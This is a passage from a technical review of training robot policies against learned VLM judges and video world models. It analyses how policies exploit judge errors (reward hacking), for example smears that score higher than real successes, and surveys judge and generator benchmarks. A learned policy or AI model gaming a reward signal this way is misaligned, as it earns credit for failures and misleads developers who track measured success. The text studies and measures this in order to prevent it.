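$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar{r}_c - \bar{r}}{\beta}\right)$$

Here r̄_c is the mean reward for that outcome and r̄ is the mean reward over all rollouts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when r̄_c is above r̄. A failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success. With a weak policy, it needs only a small reward to do so, because the typical attempt is a failure that scores close to zero.

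Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to visual reward models in *CRITICHACK* and test its predictions on robot policies. They add that the average should be taken over the rollouts that an outcome can replace. For example, if a robot always stacks one of two cubes and training changes only which one, stacking the wrong cube becomes more common only if it scores higher than stacking the right one.

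Policies can drift in the same way without a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that in a simplified model of GRPO with two outcomes, good and bad, the outcome with the higher expected advantage becomes more likely, as in natural selection. In a related method they describe, each update multiplies the probability of an outcome by an exponential of its advantage. These factors compound, so many small updates can amount to strong optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the original policy prevents this, but a limit on the size of each update doesn't.

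### A failure that the generator often shows as success

Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of attempts. In another 10% it grips the lid by its wet edge and the lid slips, and in the other 70% it fails in some more obvious way. The generator shows 60% of the slips as successes but only 3% of the other failures, so it still shows about 10% of all failures as successes. With the same judge, the mean rewards are 0.815 for successes, 0.56 for slips and about 0.08 for other failures. The average over all attempts is 0.27.

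Slips earn about twice the average reward, so weak optimisation makes them more common, along with real successes. The effect of strong optimisation depends on whether the generator's errors are systematic or random, which the 60% error rate does not show. If the generator always shows certain slips as successes, such as those with a particular wrist angle, the policy can learn that angle. If every slip instead has a 60% chance of being shown as a success, the policy can learn only that slips earn 0.56 on average.

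The table shows the exact formula's results for both cases, assuming that the judge's own errors are repeatable in the first and random in the second. Each cell gives the percentages of successes, slips and other failures.

| Strength of optimisation | Same verdict every time | New random verdict each time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 / 10 / 70 | 20 / 10 / 70 |
| Weak (β = 1) | 33 / 13 / 54 | 33 / 13 / 55 |
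| Medium (β = 1/3) | 54 / 19 / 28 | 62 / 14 / 24 |
| Strong (β = 0.1) | 60 / 21 / 19 | 96 / 4 / 0 |

If the judge always gives the same attempt the same verdict, the policy eventually makes only attempts that earn a reward. Its measured success rate is then 100%, but its real success rate settles at 60%, the share of real successes among rewarded attempts. Training can't raise the real rate further, because every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar plateau when their checker accepted answers on both sides of the correct one. After about 50 updates, almost every answer earned a reward.

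With random verdicts, slips become more common at first, then decline because real successes receive higher rewards on average. This is one reason to generate several videos from the same actions, or to penalise rewards where the generator is uncertain. Results for a real generator would probably fall between the two columns.

In both columns true success rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would see nothing wrong. Graded scores can produce a worse result, because strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring outputs, even if they are rare. Suppose real successes make up 20% of attempts and score 0.80, while one attempt in a thousand produces a strange smear that scores 0.99. There is initially one smear for every 200 successes, and training multiplies this ratio by e^{0.19/β}. At β = 0.1 there is one smear for every 30 successes. At β = 0.02 there are about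 67 smears for every success, and the policy has almost stopped doing the task. A developer would see little sign of this in a short trial run with a strong penalty.

### Why a low average error is not enough

One remedy is to train the judge until its errors are very rare. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error on a reward model's data guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy trained with that model falls only slightly short of the best one. But how low the error must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed level of error, there are realistic distributions for which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a bad policy.

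A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one recorded attempt in a thousand shows a certain kind of smear, and the judge always mistakes it for success but makes no other errors. The judge's average error is only 0.1%, but a policy that produces only smears earns the maximum reward and never succeeds, so its regret is as large as possible. Ruling this out would require an average error well below 0.1%. In general, if every behaviour makes up at least a share d of the data, then an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/d on any one behaviour. But robots can move in so many ways that most behaviours hardly appear in any dataset, so d is tiny and the required accuracy is unrealistic.

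Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reweighting formula can multiply the share of any behaviour by at most e^{1/β}. Suppose the starting policy never succeeds but produces the smear once in a thousand attempts. At β = 1 the smear's share stays below 0.3%, but at β = 0.1 it reaches 96%. The same calculation applies to a real success that starts out equally rare, so a penalty weak enough to let the policy learn a rare skill also lets it learn an equally rare exploit.

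## Tests of judges on recorded and generated video

Before using a judge to train a policy, developers usually test it on a fixed set of videos whose outcomes people have labelled. The measured error rates therefore describe the judge before any policy has adapted to its verdicts.

### An early success detector

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions such as whether an agent had put a cactus to the left of a sofa. People marked when each attempt succeeded. The researchers cut the videos into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended with the task done.

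They trained a separate version for each of three domains: a simulated house, a real robot arm that inserts and removes gears, and Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities like washing dishes. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| House: new attempts at familiar tasks | 83.4% |
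| House: familiar tasks, new agents | 85.0% |
| House: new tasks | 59.3% |
| Gears: camera moved | 76–91% |
| Gears: extra objects in view | 82–96% |
| First-person video: new videos | 62% |

In the house, people agreed with each other only enough to score about 88%, so the model was close to the ceiling on familiar tasks. It also coped well with a moved camera, which reduced an older type of classifier to guessing on some gear tasks. But it did little better than chance on new tasks and on new first-person videos, even though it scored 99% on the first-person videos it had trained on. (It scored 94–96% on gear insertion from the usual camera, but that test set included all the training episodes.)

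The house test counted an attempt as a success if any of its clips was judged a success. Combining verdicts this way can add errors. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of clips and its errors are independent, it will wrongly pass about 14% of failed attempts that contain three clips.

### Two judges built for robots

Flamingo is long obsolete, and more recent judges start from stronger VLMs and train on data from many kinds of robots. Their developers' main problem is a shortage of failures in the training data, because most robot datasets consist of demonstrations recorded for policies to copy.

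Lee and colleagues made examples of failure from successful demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million recordings of real robots. They kept the video but changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short so that the task was unfinished at the end, and they added real successes and failures from RoboArena, where people score robot policies on tasks they make up. With the resulting 45,072 examples, they trained RoboReward, a version of Qwen3-VL with either 4 or 8 billion parameters (4B or 8B). It grades the end of an attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (task done perfectly). A 4 means that the attempt missed one minor requirement.

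Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's average error on the team's benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points, while its error on RoboArena videos hardly changed. RoboArena uses a single type of robot, and training on its failures apparently didn't help the model recognise failures elsewhere.

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 videos of tasks that were not in the training data. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.69, followed by GPT-5 at 0.81. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.91. These are models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 mini's high rank deserves some caution because the model helped create the artificial failures and check their scores. A person then verified each test example, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while doing so.

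An average error is also a poor measure of false positives. A judge that is off by one point on two thirds of attempts has an error of 0.67. So does a judge that scores five out of six attempts correctly and gives full marks to the sixth, a complete failure. The second judge is much more dangerous to train against. The average also hides large differences between datasets. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set where two arms handle a towel.

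*Robometer* describes a judge trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. Nobody had graded most of these failures, so the researchers trained the model to compare videos as well as to predict progress and success. Given two videos, it learns to pick the one that better fits the instruction. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task, and others show two different tasks. In a third kind, the worse video is a demonstration that partly runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work.

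These comparisons address a weakness in the usual test of progress judges, which measures how closely predicted progress tracks elapsed time in successful videos. A judge could get a perfect score by ignoring the video and raising its prediction steadily over time. On simulated LIBERO tasks, a version of Robometer trained only to predict progress reached a correlation of 0.96 on this test, but its final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged only 0.11 higher for successes than for failures. Adding comparisons and failed attempts to the training raised the gap to 0.46.

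*Robometer* therefore also tests whether judges rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. It uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. None of the judges had trained on the test videos, although some of the robot types in them also appear in Robometer's training data.

| Judge | Error on RoboRewardBench (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
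|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, trained on all its data | – | 0.64 |

A different RoboReward model does better on each test. Part of Robometer's lead in the ranking test may also come from its finer scale. RoboReward has only five possible scores, so it often gives two attempts the same score, and a tie gets no credit. Each team designed the test that its own model won. A developer choosing a judge would do better to label some attempts by their own robot and test the judges on those.

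### A judge that said yes too often

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, tested a judge that filters generated rollouts. They fine-tuned the 4B version of Qwen3-VL on labelled attempts by their own robot at tasks such as stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping peanuts. The judge received 16 frames and output yes or no. They compared its outputs with human labels for 40 attempts.

| Human label | Judge answered yes | Judge answered no |
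|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge passed 68% of the successes and 44% of the failures. With so few attempts, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 25% and 66%, and even 25% would be bad. Keeping only the attempts the judge accepted raised the share of successes from 55% to 65%, so the filter was only slightly better than keeping everything, even after fine-tuning on the same tasks.

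Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. The stricter rule can't recover any of the seven missed successes and could add more, because any attempt that clears 0.8 would also have got a plain yes.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the training method. Guo and colleagues train the policy to imitate accepted attempts and ignore the rest, so a missed success wastes only one of the 500 videos they generate per task. A false positive is worse because the policy learns to copy a failure. A missed success does more harm under GRPO, where it can push the policy away from a correct solution. A cut-off that suits imitation could therefore be too strict for GRPO. A strict filter may also keep mostly easily recognised successes, such as a neat stack in full view of the camera,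 and leave the policy with few examples of the others.

### Whether accuracy carries over to generated frames

Nearly all of these tests used real or simulated footage. The 40 attempts may be the exception, since Guo and colleagues don't specify whether those videos came from a camera or from their generator.

The clearest warning comes from Quevedo and colleagues, who found 9% true success but 50% measured success in generated video. Even if their judge recognised every success, it must have passed about 45% of the failures, although it had passed no failures in LIBERO's own frames.

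In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for LIBERO tasks in generated video, changing the judge but keeping the generator the same. This comparison shows how useful each judge was but gives no error rates. The policies succeeded in 43.4% of attempts before this training. The average rose to 54.5% with an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL as the judge, but fell to 40.0% with a small classifier trained on ten demonstrations per group of tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifier, which had seen only clean expert demonstrations and badly misjudged the messier generated videos.

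Robometer did about as well as Qwen3-VL on average, at 53.2%. On long tasks, however, it raised success by only 1.6 points, compared with 10.6 for Qwen3-VL, even though it was trained on real recordings of the same tasks. This could mean that what it learned from real frames didn't transfer to long generated videos, in which errors build up. But *Robometer* warns that the model can lose track of earlier events in very long tasks, which would be a problem with real video too.

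Wang and colleagues also found a generator error that directly misleads the judge. Their generator uses the first frame as a reference throughout the rollout to keep the scene consistent. In unfamiliar scenes, it sometimes pasted copies of objects into their original positions in later frames. The video could then show a bowl both on the shelf and where it started. The researchers reduced the problem by gradually adding noise to the first frame during the rollout.

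Their results also suggest that the judge can limit how much training helps. In the LIBERO benchmark, the Goal tasks test new goals and the Spatial tasks test new arrangements of objects. Training with the simulator's true outcomes improved success by 13.0 points on Goal and 14.2 on Spatial. Training in generated video with Qwen3-VL as the judge improved it by only 6.0 points on Goal but 17.8 on Spatial. The judge is the likeliest cause of this gap. Wang and colleagues report that its verdicts were less reliable on Goal, whereas the generator's Goal videos were closer to real ones than its Spatial videos were, by a standard measure.

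None of these comparisons fully separates the judge's errors from the generator's. Quevedo and colleagues tested the judge alone and then both models together. Guo and colleagues tested each model alone, but on different videos. They tested the generator by replaying recorded actions in it and checking whether the outcome matched. To separate the errors fully, a study would have to establish three things about the same generated video: what a careful person sees in it, how the judge rules on it, and what the actions would really have done.

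### Recurrent mistakes

Several judges share some errors, including calling success too early. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel ended the attempt still holding it above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored this 5 out of 5. It gave the same score when a robot trying to open a drawer never gripped the handle and the drawer stayed shut.

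The researchers then asked the model to describe the videos. For the closed drawer, it correctly identified the box, the handle and a can of green beans in the background, but it also described the gripper closing on the handle and pulling, which did not happen. In another video the robot did open the drawer, but the model's description ended with the gripper near the handle, and it gave the video a score of 2. In both cases the model described the scene correctly but got the action that determined whether the robot succeeded wrong. These descriptions were written afterwards, so they may not reflect how the model arrived at its scores.

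Training labels can encourage a model to report success too early. Operators often kept recording after a task was finished, so *Robometer* uses a cut-off to mark when the task was complete. Each data source has a single cut-off, chosen after watching ten of its recordings and set at the point where about 90% of the attempts were complete. Roughly one recording in ten may therefore carry a success label before the task is done. *Robometer* also leaves out success labels for frames just before completion because these frames are often ambiguous. This avoids some wrong labels but gives the model little practice at telling "almost done" from "done".

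Spatial relations are difficult partly because language is ambiguous. If the camera faces the robot, "left of the plate" means opposite sides from the camera's and the robot's points of view. Lee and colleagues told their labelling model to use the robot's point of view, or the camera's if the robot's base is out of sight. A judge without this rule can read the picture correctly and still give the wrong verdict. The example of the monkey above the towel also involves depth, as does the hand in front of the ball.

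Judges can also overlook which object the robot moved. *Robometer* reports that RoboReward 4B frequently gave the top score for unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, when it was used to train a real arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with the Robometer model. The paper doesn't count these errors. RoboReward's developers had trained it to grade the end of an attempt, but the *Robometer* researchers asked it for verdicts during the attempt, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

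In a fixed test, Robometer picked the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks. When both videos showed the same task, it picked the better attempt in 82.5% of pairs. The first result suggests that Robometer can detect gross mismatches, but two different tasks usually differ in more than one object. It is harder to catch a robot that puts the wrong can in the right basket. If a test set contains few such attempts, a judge can get them wrong and still have a high overall AUROC.

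The last weakness is in judging small details at the end of a task. RoboReward's scoring instructions treat letting go of the object as a minor requirement, so an attempt can get 4 out of 5 without it. The prompt used to create artificial failures also told the model not to write instructions about releasing the gripper. Shortened videos may fill some of this gap by ending before the release. *Robometer* notes that a judge also can't directly observe contact forces or whether a grip is secure, so a lid that is about to slip looks the same as one that isn't.

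### Attempts that are missing from the test set

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test partly predicts how well it trains a policy. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with judges of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on held-out attempts and the trained policy's success. On a real arm, training with RoboReward 8B raised success at moving the monkey from 5% to 50%, while training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had done worse on the benchmark, raised it only to 10%. Success reached 75% when a person gave the rewards.

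These results show that agents tend to learn better from a more accurate judge, but not that its remaining errors are safe from exploitation. Du and colleagues came closer to testing this when they ran their judge on agents that were absent from its training data, and it remained accurate. But those agents had not learned from the judge's verdicts, so their training gave them no incentive to produce the attempts it gets wrong.

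A large test set alone doesn't solve this. Suppose a robot initially leaves a lid balanced on the handle of the pot once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge always gives that result full marks. A test set of 2,831 attempts by that robot has a 25% chance of containing at least one example. One example would add about 0.001 points to the average error. A training run of 50,000 attempts would produce about five examples even if the policy never learned to repeat the behavior.

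## Tests of whether generated video shows failures as failures

To measure how often a generator shows a failure as a success, researchers first run a sequence of actions on a robot or in a physics simulator, so they know the outcome. They then give the generator the same starting image and actions and compare the two videos. In a simple example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows the gripper lifting it.

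### Why generators lean towards success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a generator trains on many videos in which a gripper closes and an object rises with it, and on very few in which the gripper comes up empty. *MiraBench* describes the likely result as a product of two factors:

$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{start}, \text{actions}) \propto p_{prior}(\text{video} \mid \text{start}) \times p_{residual}(\text{video} \mid \text{start}, \text{actions})$$

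The prior reflects what usually follows such a starting image, and the residual reflects what the actions change. If the starting image makes success nine times as likely as failure and the actions favour failure by three to one, success is still three times as likely as failure. The generator then shows success in 75% of videos.

Adding failures to the data may not solve this. Xu and colleagues consider a dataset with only one action a for each situation x, so that a = π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), the simpler predictor q(x) = f(x, π(x)) gives the same output on every recorded example and so has the same training loss. A network can therefore fit all the recordings, including the failures, without using the actions. For example, it might learn that lids near the edge of the table tend to fall.

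Two actions from the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails, rule out this shortcut. A predictor that ignores the actions must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is one half, which gives a total logarithmic loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for the pair. A predictor that uses the actions can bring the loss close to zero. Without such pairs, the proof shows only that a network could ignore the actions, since similar situations elsewhere in the data may still teach it what the actions do.

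The bias toward showing success can also grow during a rollout because generators work from their own earlier frames. If a generated frame wrongly shows the lid in the gripper, the next frames continue from there, and in the training data a held lid usually ends up on the pot. Long tasks give such errors many chances to start. Wang and colleagues' generator produces eight frames per round, so it needs 59 rounds to match the average length of a recording from LIBERO's long tasks, which is 472 frames.

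### First-frame ghosting

In each round, this generator receives compressed versions of its latest 24 frames and of the rollout's first frame, the only real image it gets. In unfamiliar scenes it relies too heavily on that first frame, which is why it drew a second bowl in the original position. Wang and colleagues call this error first-frame ghosting.

Ghosting spoils the motion because the duplicate becomes part of the input for later rounds. The policy also chooses its next actions from these frames, so it may reach for a bowl it has already moved. Ghosting probably makes the judge miss real successes more often than report false ones, because it restores the starting layout, in which the task is usually not yet done. Wang and colleagues show examples of the problem but don't count how often it happens.

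### Actions designed to fail

*MiraBench* alters a successful sequence of actions in one of six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, an unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or an overshot approach. It measures how often a generator shows the failure that should follow. The table shows four versions of DreamDojo, a generator that takes motor commands as input. Two of them were trained further on successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot, GR-1.

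| Version of DreamDojo | Tasks completed with the original actions | Failures preserved with altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| 2 billion, trained further | 92% | 23.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| 14 billion, trained further | 92% | 12.8% |

Further training made the generators much better at showing success when the actions were good. But the smaller generator became worse at showing failure, and the larger one was poor at it from the start, so scale alone doesn't seem to help.

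The larger model completed only 18% of tasks with good actions, so it almost certainly didn't show clear successes in 87% of cases with bad ones. The failure test checks whether the altered video still matches the successful version, so it probably also counts videos in which the change had no effect but the task wasn't completed. The percentages appear to be based on about 39 cases per model. VLMs did the scoring, and their scores matched human labels more than 85% of the time.

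Of six generators that take written instructions instead of motor commands, one preserved 30.8% of failures and the other five preserved between 35.9% and 87.2%. Their test was easier because the instructions described the failure.

A more basic problem is that *MiraBench* assumes the altered actions fail and never runs them to check. Xu and colleagues used the same six alterations but ran every sequence in a simulator. For the LIBERO-Goal tasks, they took 56 successful demonstrations and applied each alteration at five strengths, starting from a chosen moment and leaving earlier actions unchanged. Only 484 of the 1,680 attempts failed, and the other 71% still succeeded. Even at full strength, the slip while carrying caused failure in only 5 of 56 attempts. *MiraBench*'s alterations may be more severe, but some of the successes it counts as hallucinations could be correct predictions.

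### Wrong values and wrong frames

Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy, a single network that outputs a robot's actions, future frames and a value that predicts success. Their best-known result concerns the value, not the frames. If the value is wrong, developers can replace it with a separate judge that looks at the frames, but this doesn't help if the frames show a false success.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on LIBERO's official data and counted how often it gave a verified failure a value above 0.5.

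| LIBERO tasks | Failures valued above 0.5 | Successes valued at 0.5 or below | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
| Spatial | 64.0% | 36.3% | 0.522 |
| Object | 53.9% | 57.4% | 0.466 |
| Long | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |

The share of failures with high values ranges from 2.5% to 79.6%, but the AUROC is close to chance everywhere, even though the model's training data included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records. The model was still a good policy, completing 95.6% to 99.0% of the tasks in each group when it controlled the robot.

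The model did detect some alterations. On the Goal tasks, the AUROC was 0.88 for an overshot approach, which sends the whole arm to the wrong place. It was only 0.45 for a weak grip and 0.41 for a tilted wrist, which are small changes that decide the outcome. In a version of the model for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, the predicted value changed by less than 0.01 when Xu and colleagues froze the actions, reversed their order or opened both grippers. They did not run these edited sequences, but few tasks seem likely to succeed with the actions reversed.

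The 79.6% figure may overstate the problem in new scenes. Most of the demonstrations that Xu and colleagues altered were also in the official training data, so the model may have reproduced the successful endings it was trained on. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations outside that data, and the rate for those was 28.3%. But those 53 came from just three demonstrations, too few to tell whether the rate was lower because the scenes were new or because the tasks were different. The model also predicted only 16 actions ahead, so in some cases the failure had not happened by the end of the prediction.

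To test the frames themselves, Xu and colleagues compared the predicted image with recorded images of a success and a failure:

$$s = d(\text{predicted}, \text{real failure}) - d(\text{predicted}, \text{real success})$$

Here d is the mean squared distance between compressed versions of the images. If s is positive, the predicted image is closer to the success. On 231 of the Goal failures, 55.8% of the predicted images were closer to the success, while 72.7% of the values were above 0.5. The two percentages use different criteria, so they don't show that the images are more reliable than the values. But the image can be wrong when the value is right. For failures from a tilted wrist, retraining on verified failures reduced the share of high values from 93.9% to 24.5%, but the share of success-like images only from 100% to 81.6%.

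The researchers tested a generator called Ctrl-World on a physical arm that had to pick up a cup and place it. They had adapted the generator to the scene using only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 verified failures (92%), the predicted image was closer to the success.

The distance measure probably counts more failures as successes than a person would. Three volunteers, who saw only generated videos, judged the predictions for 15 failing sequences. The majority saw a success in 8 of them, while the distance measure counted 13. An image can be closer to the success overall because the arm is in the right place, even if the cup isn't. The volunteers' verdicts are the better estimate of what would mislead any observer, but with only 15 videos, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 75%.

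### Failures from ordinary policies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, used failures that occurred naturally rather than adding a fixed tilt to the wrist at a chosen moment, which is rarely how policies fail. Four robot policies attempted three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, under an easy and a hard visual setting, for a total of 24 conditions with ten attempts each. The researchers then replayed each attempt's actions in two video generators, Ctrl-World and their own DreamTrue. People judged the videos without knowing which generator had made them.

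| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 (18%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |
| Real successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 (14%) | 11 of 96 (11%) |
| Average error in a condition's success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average overestimate of success | 5.42 points | 0.42 points |

The first row is close to a direct measurement of h, the probability that a generator shows a failure as a success, because people judged the frames and a simulator supplied the true outcomes.

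Ctrl-World overestimated success most clearly where true success was low. A straight line fitted to its results predicts about 9% imagined success for a policy that never succeeds, but almost no error for one that always does. This is partly arithmetic, because a generator's mistakes can only raise the imagined success rate of a policy that always fails, but can also lower that of a better policy.

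DreamTrue's average overestimate is tiny only because its 12 false successes and 11 hidden successes almost cancel. They would not cancel during training on a task that the policy can't yet do, because there would be no real successes to hide. If each failure independently had an 8% chance of appearing as a success, about half of all GRPO groups of eight failures would contain at least one false success, even with a perfect judge. At Ctrl-World's rate, 80% of these groups would contain one.

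DreamTrue had trained on other recordings from RoboTwin, which may explain part of its lead. It had also trained further against a model that detects visual defects, including objects that rise without a proper grasp.

### Why visual quality scores miss the problem

The position of a robot's arm follows almost directly from its actions, but the position of an object also depends on whether the gripper touches it and how firmly it holds it. A video generator has to predict that contact. Duan and colleagues tested this difference in seven generators by replaying actions from 335 real recordings. In the recordings that people produced, which last about two minutes each, roughly 40% of the individual manipulation attempts fail. The generators could follow the arm accurately and still get the object wrong.

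*World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model, scored 89.4 on the benchmark for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the object. Its visual fidelity score fell from 53.99 over the first 30 seconds to 26.60 over whole recordings.

*DreamTrue* reports similar evidence. Before further training, its video generator followed the gripper's path under altered actions better than all four outside models tested, yet people found implausible interactions between robot and object in 48.12% of its videos. Further training reduced this to 6.25%. A combined score from 15 visual measures fell slightly, from 72.84 to 72.51, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the worse simulator.

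One reason is that Li and colleagues calculated the visual score on recorded actions, while the defects appeared when they altered the actions. In a dataset of mostly successful demonstrations, a generator that always predicts success will usually be right.

Another reason is that these scores average over the whole image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure, compares a generated frame with the real one pixel by pixel. Suppose a generated frame is perfect except that the lid is on the pot instead of beside it. If this changes 2% of the pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018, and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/0.0018), or 27.4 decibels. DreamTrue had the best PSNR in its comparison, 23.06 decibels, so a video with the wrong outcome could score well above it.

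Scores computed from the generated video alone cannot distinguish a generator that follows actions from one that defaults to plausible successes, because a hallucinated grasp can look realistic. *MiraBench* makes this claim about all visual quality metrics, which is too strong. Measures such as PSNR, which compare the generated video with the real one, do detect the misplaced lid, though only weakly.

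*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using a second model to infer robot actions from generated video and then running those actions in the real world. Success fell to about 0% for most generators, but one, WoW, reached 40.74%. Some of these failures may come from the model that infers the actions, so this test gives weaker evidence about hallucination than replaying known actions does.

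### Failures at the wrong stage

During training, the policy reacts to the generated frames, so an early error changes what it does next. Replaying recorded actions leaves out this effect. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore let policies act inside seven generators and compared their failures with those of the same policies in a simulator. On RoboTwin, it used 20 tasks and five policies, with 50 attempts for each combination.

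In one task, a robot has to arrange blocks by size. A policy called FastWAM failed at an identified stage in 88% of its attempts in a simulator and 90% of its attempts in a video generator called A2World. A2World closely matched the simulator's success rate, but not the stages at which the policy failed. The policy failed to grip the small block in 66% of attempts in the simulator but only 20% in A2World, where it more often failed later, while placing a block. In another generator, DreamDojo, it failed at the grip in just 6% of attempts. Most likely, the generators showed the policy gripping the block when it would have missed. A judge that checks only the final result would still be right about these attempts, but one that rewards progress would reward a grasp that should have failed.

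This mismatch was common. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each generator reproduced the differences between policies, using correlations in which 1 is perfect agreement. DW05 had the highest correlation for success rates, 0.60, but only 0.05 for the stages at which policies fail. No generator exceeded 0.10 for stages. When they ran the simulator a second time, the correlation for stages was 0.90, so chance explains little of the generators' low correlations there.

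They also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy unreliable. They selected 60 pairs of similar RoboTwin scenes in which the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, and re-estimated the rates with new random seeds. The generators understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. Understating the difference does not always mean a generator is optimistic, since one that shows failure in both scenes also understates it.

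In one pair, a policy's success at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers turned the bottle by 20 degrees. Two video generators showed a 20-point drop, one showed no change, and four showed the policy doing better. Training in those four would give the policy more reward at the angle where it always fails.

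## Training against a judge in simulators that record the true outcome

Physics simulators and video games can record whether the agent succeeded, so researchers can tell when a policy is exploiting the judge by earning reward for failures. Researchers can also train a second policy from the same starting point on the true outcome. If only the policy trained on the judge's reward fails at the task, neither the task nor the learning algorithm caused the failure.

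### Rewards for falling off a cliff

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys while avoiding traps; Crafter, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft; and Minigrid, where the agent has to visit objects in a given order. A written walkthrough split each game into steps such as "climb down the middle ladder". The judge used CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, to compare embeddings of the game's frames with an embedding of the current step.

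The researchers first tested the judge on pairs of clips and instructions that they had altered so the two no longer matched. They played clips backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two joined clips, and cut off the second half of a two-part task. The judge still gave high scores, even though its training had included similar altered pairs as negative examples. Huang and colleagues also warn that such a judge may confuse "take the red pill" with "take the blue pill" because most of the words are the same, which would be a wrong-object failure in a robot task.

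During training, agents collected rewards across large parts of each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where they had to grab a key and leave the room, they even earned rewards for falling off cliffs. The table compares two versions of the judge against an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for seeing something new, regardless of the instructions. The scores combine success rates over all the steps, and their scales differ between games.

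| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Judge that sees the latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Judge that sees several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Latest-frame judge and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |

Agents did worse with a judge than with no added reward, and in Minigrid the judge also cancelled most of the benefit of the exploration bonus.

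On recorded Crafter clips, 98% of the judge's positive verdicts were correct, and Huang and colleagues conclude that high precision on a fixed test doesn't guarantee a good agent. This is plausible, but Crafter is weak evidence for it. The walkthrough held the agents back because it didn't cover what to do when zombies attack, and a perfect judge would have enforced the same walkthrough. The precision figure is also doubtful, because the same table gives a recall of 0.97 and an F1 score of only 0.85. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, so it should lie between them.

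### Are false positives worse than missed successes?

To control the errors exactly, Huang and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that reads the game's internal state. One version failed to reward a set percentage of the targets. Another rewarded every target but also paid a small one-time reward at places covering the same percentage of the map. These false positives did more harm than the missed rewards, but the comparison is uneven because 10% of a map contains far more places than 10% of a short list of targets.

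A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The learning score in the table is higher for agents that collect reward earlier in training.

| Reward added to the game's own | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | all runs failed | 0% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect judge | 0.287 | 100% |
| Bonus and perfect judge | 0.608 | 100% |
| Bonus and judge that also pays near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
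| Bonus and judge that ignores the order of steps | 0.051 | 16.7% |

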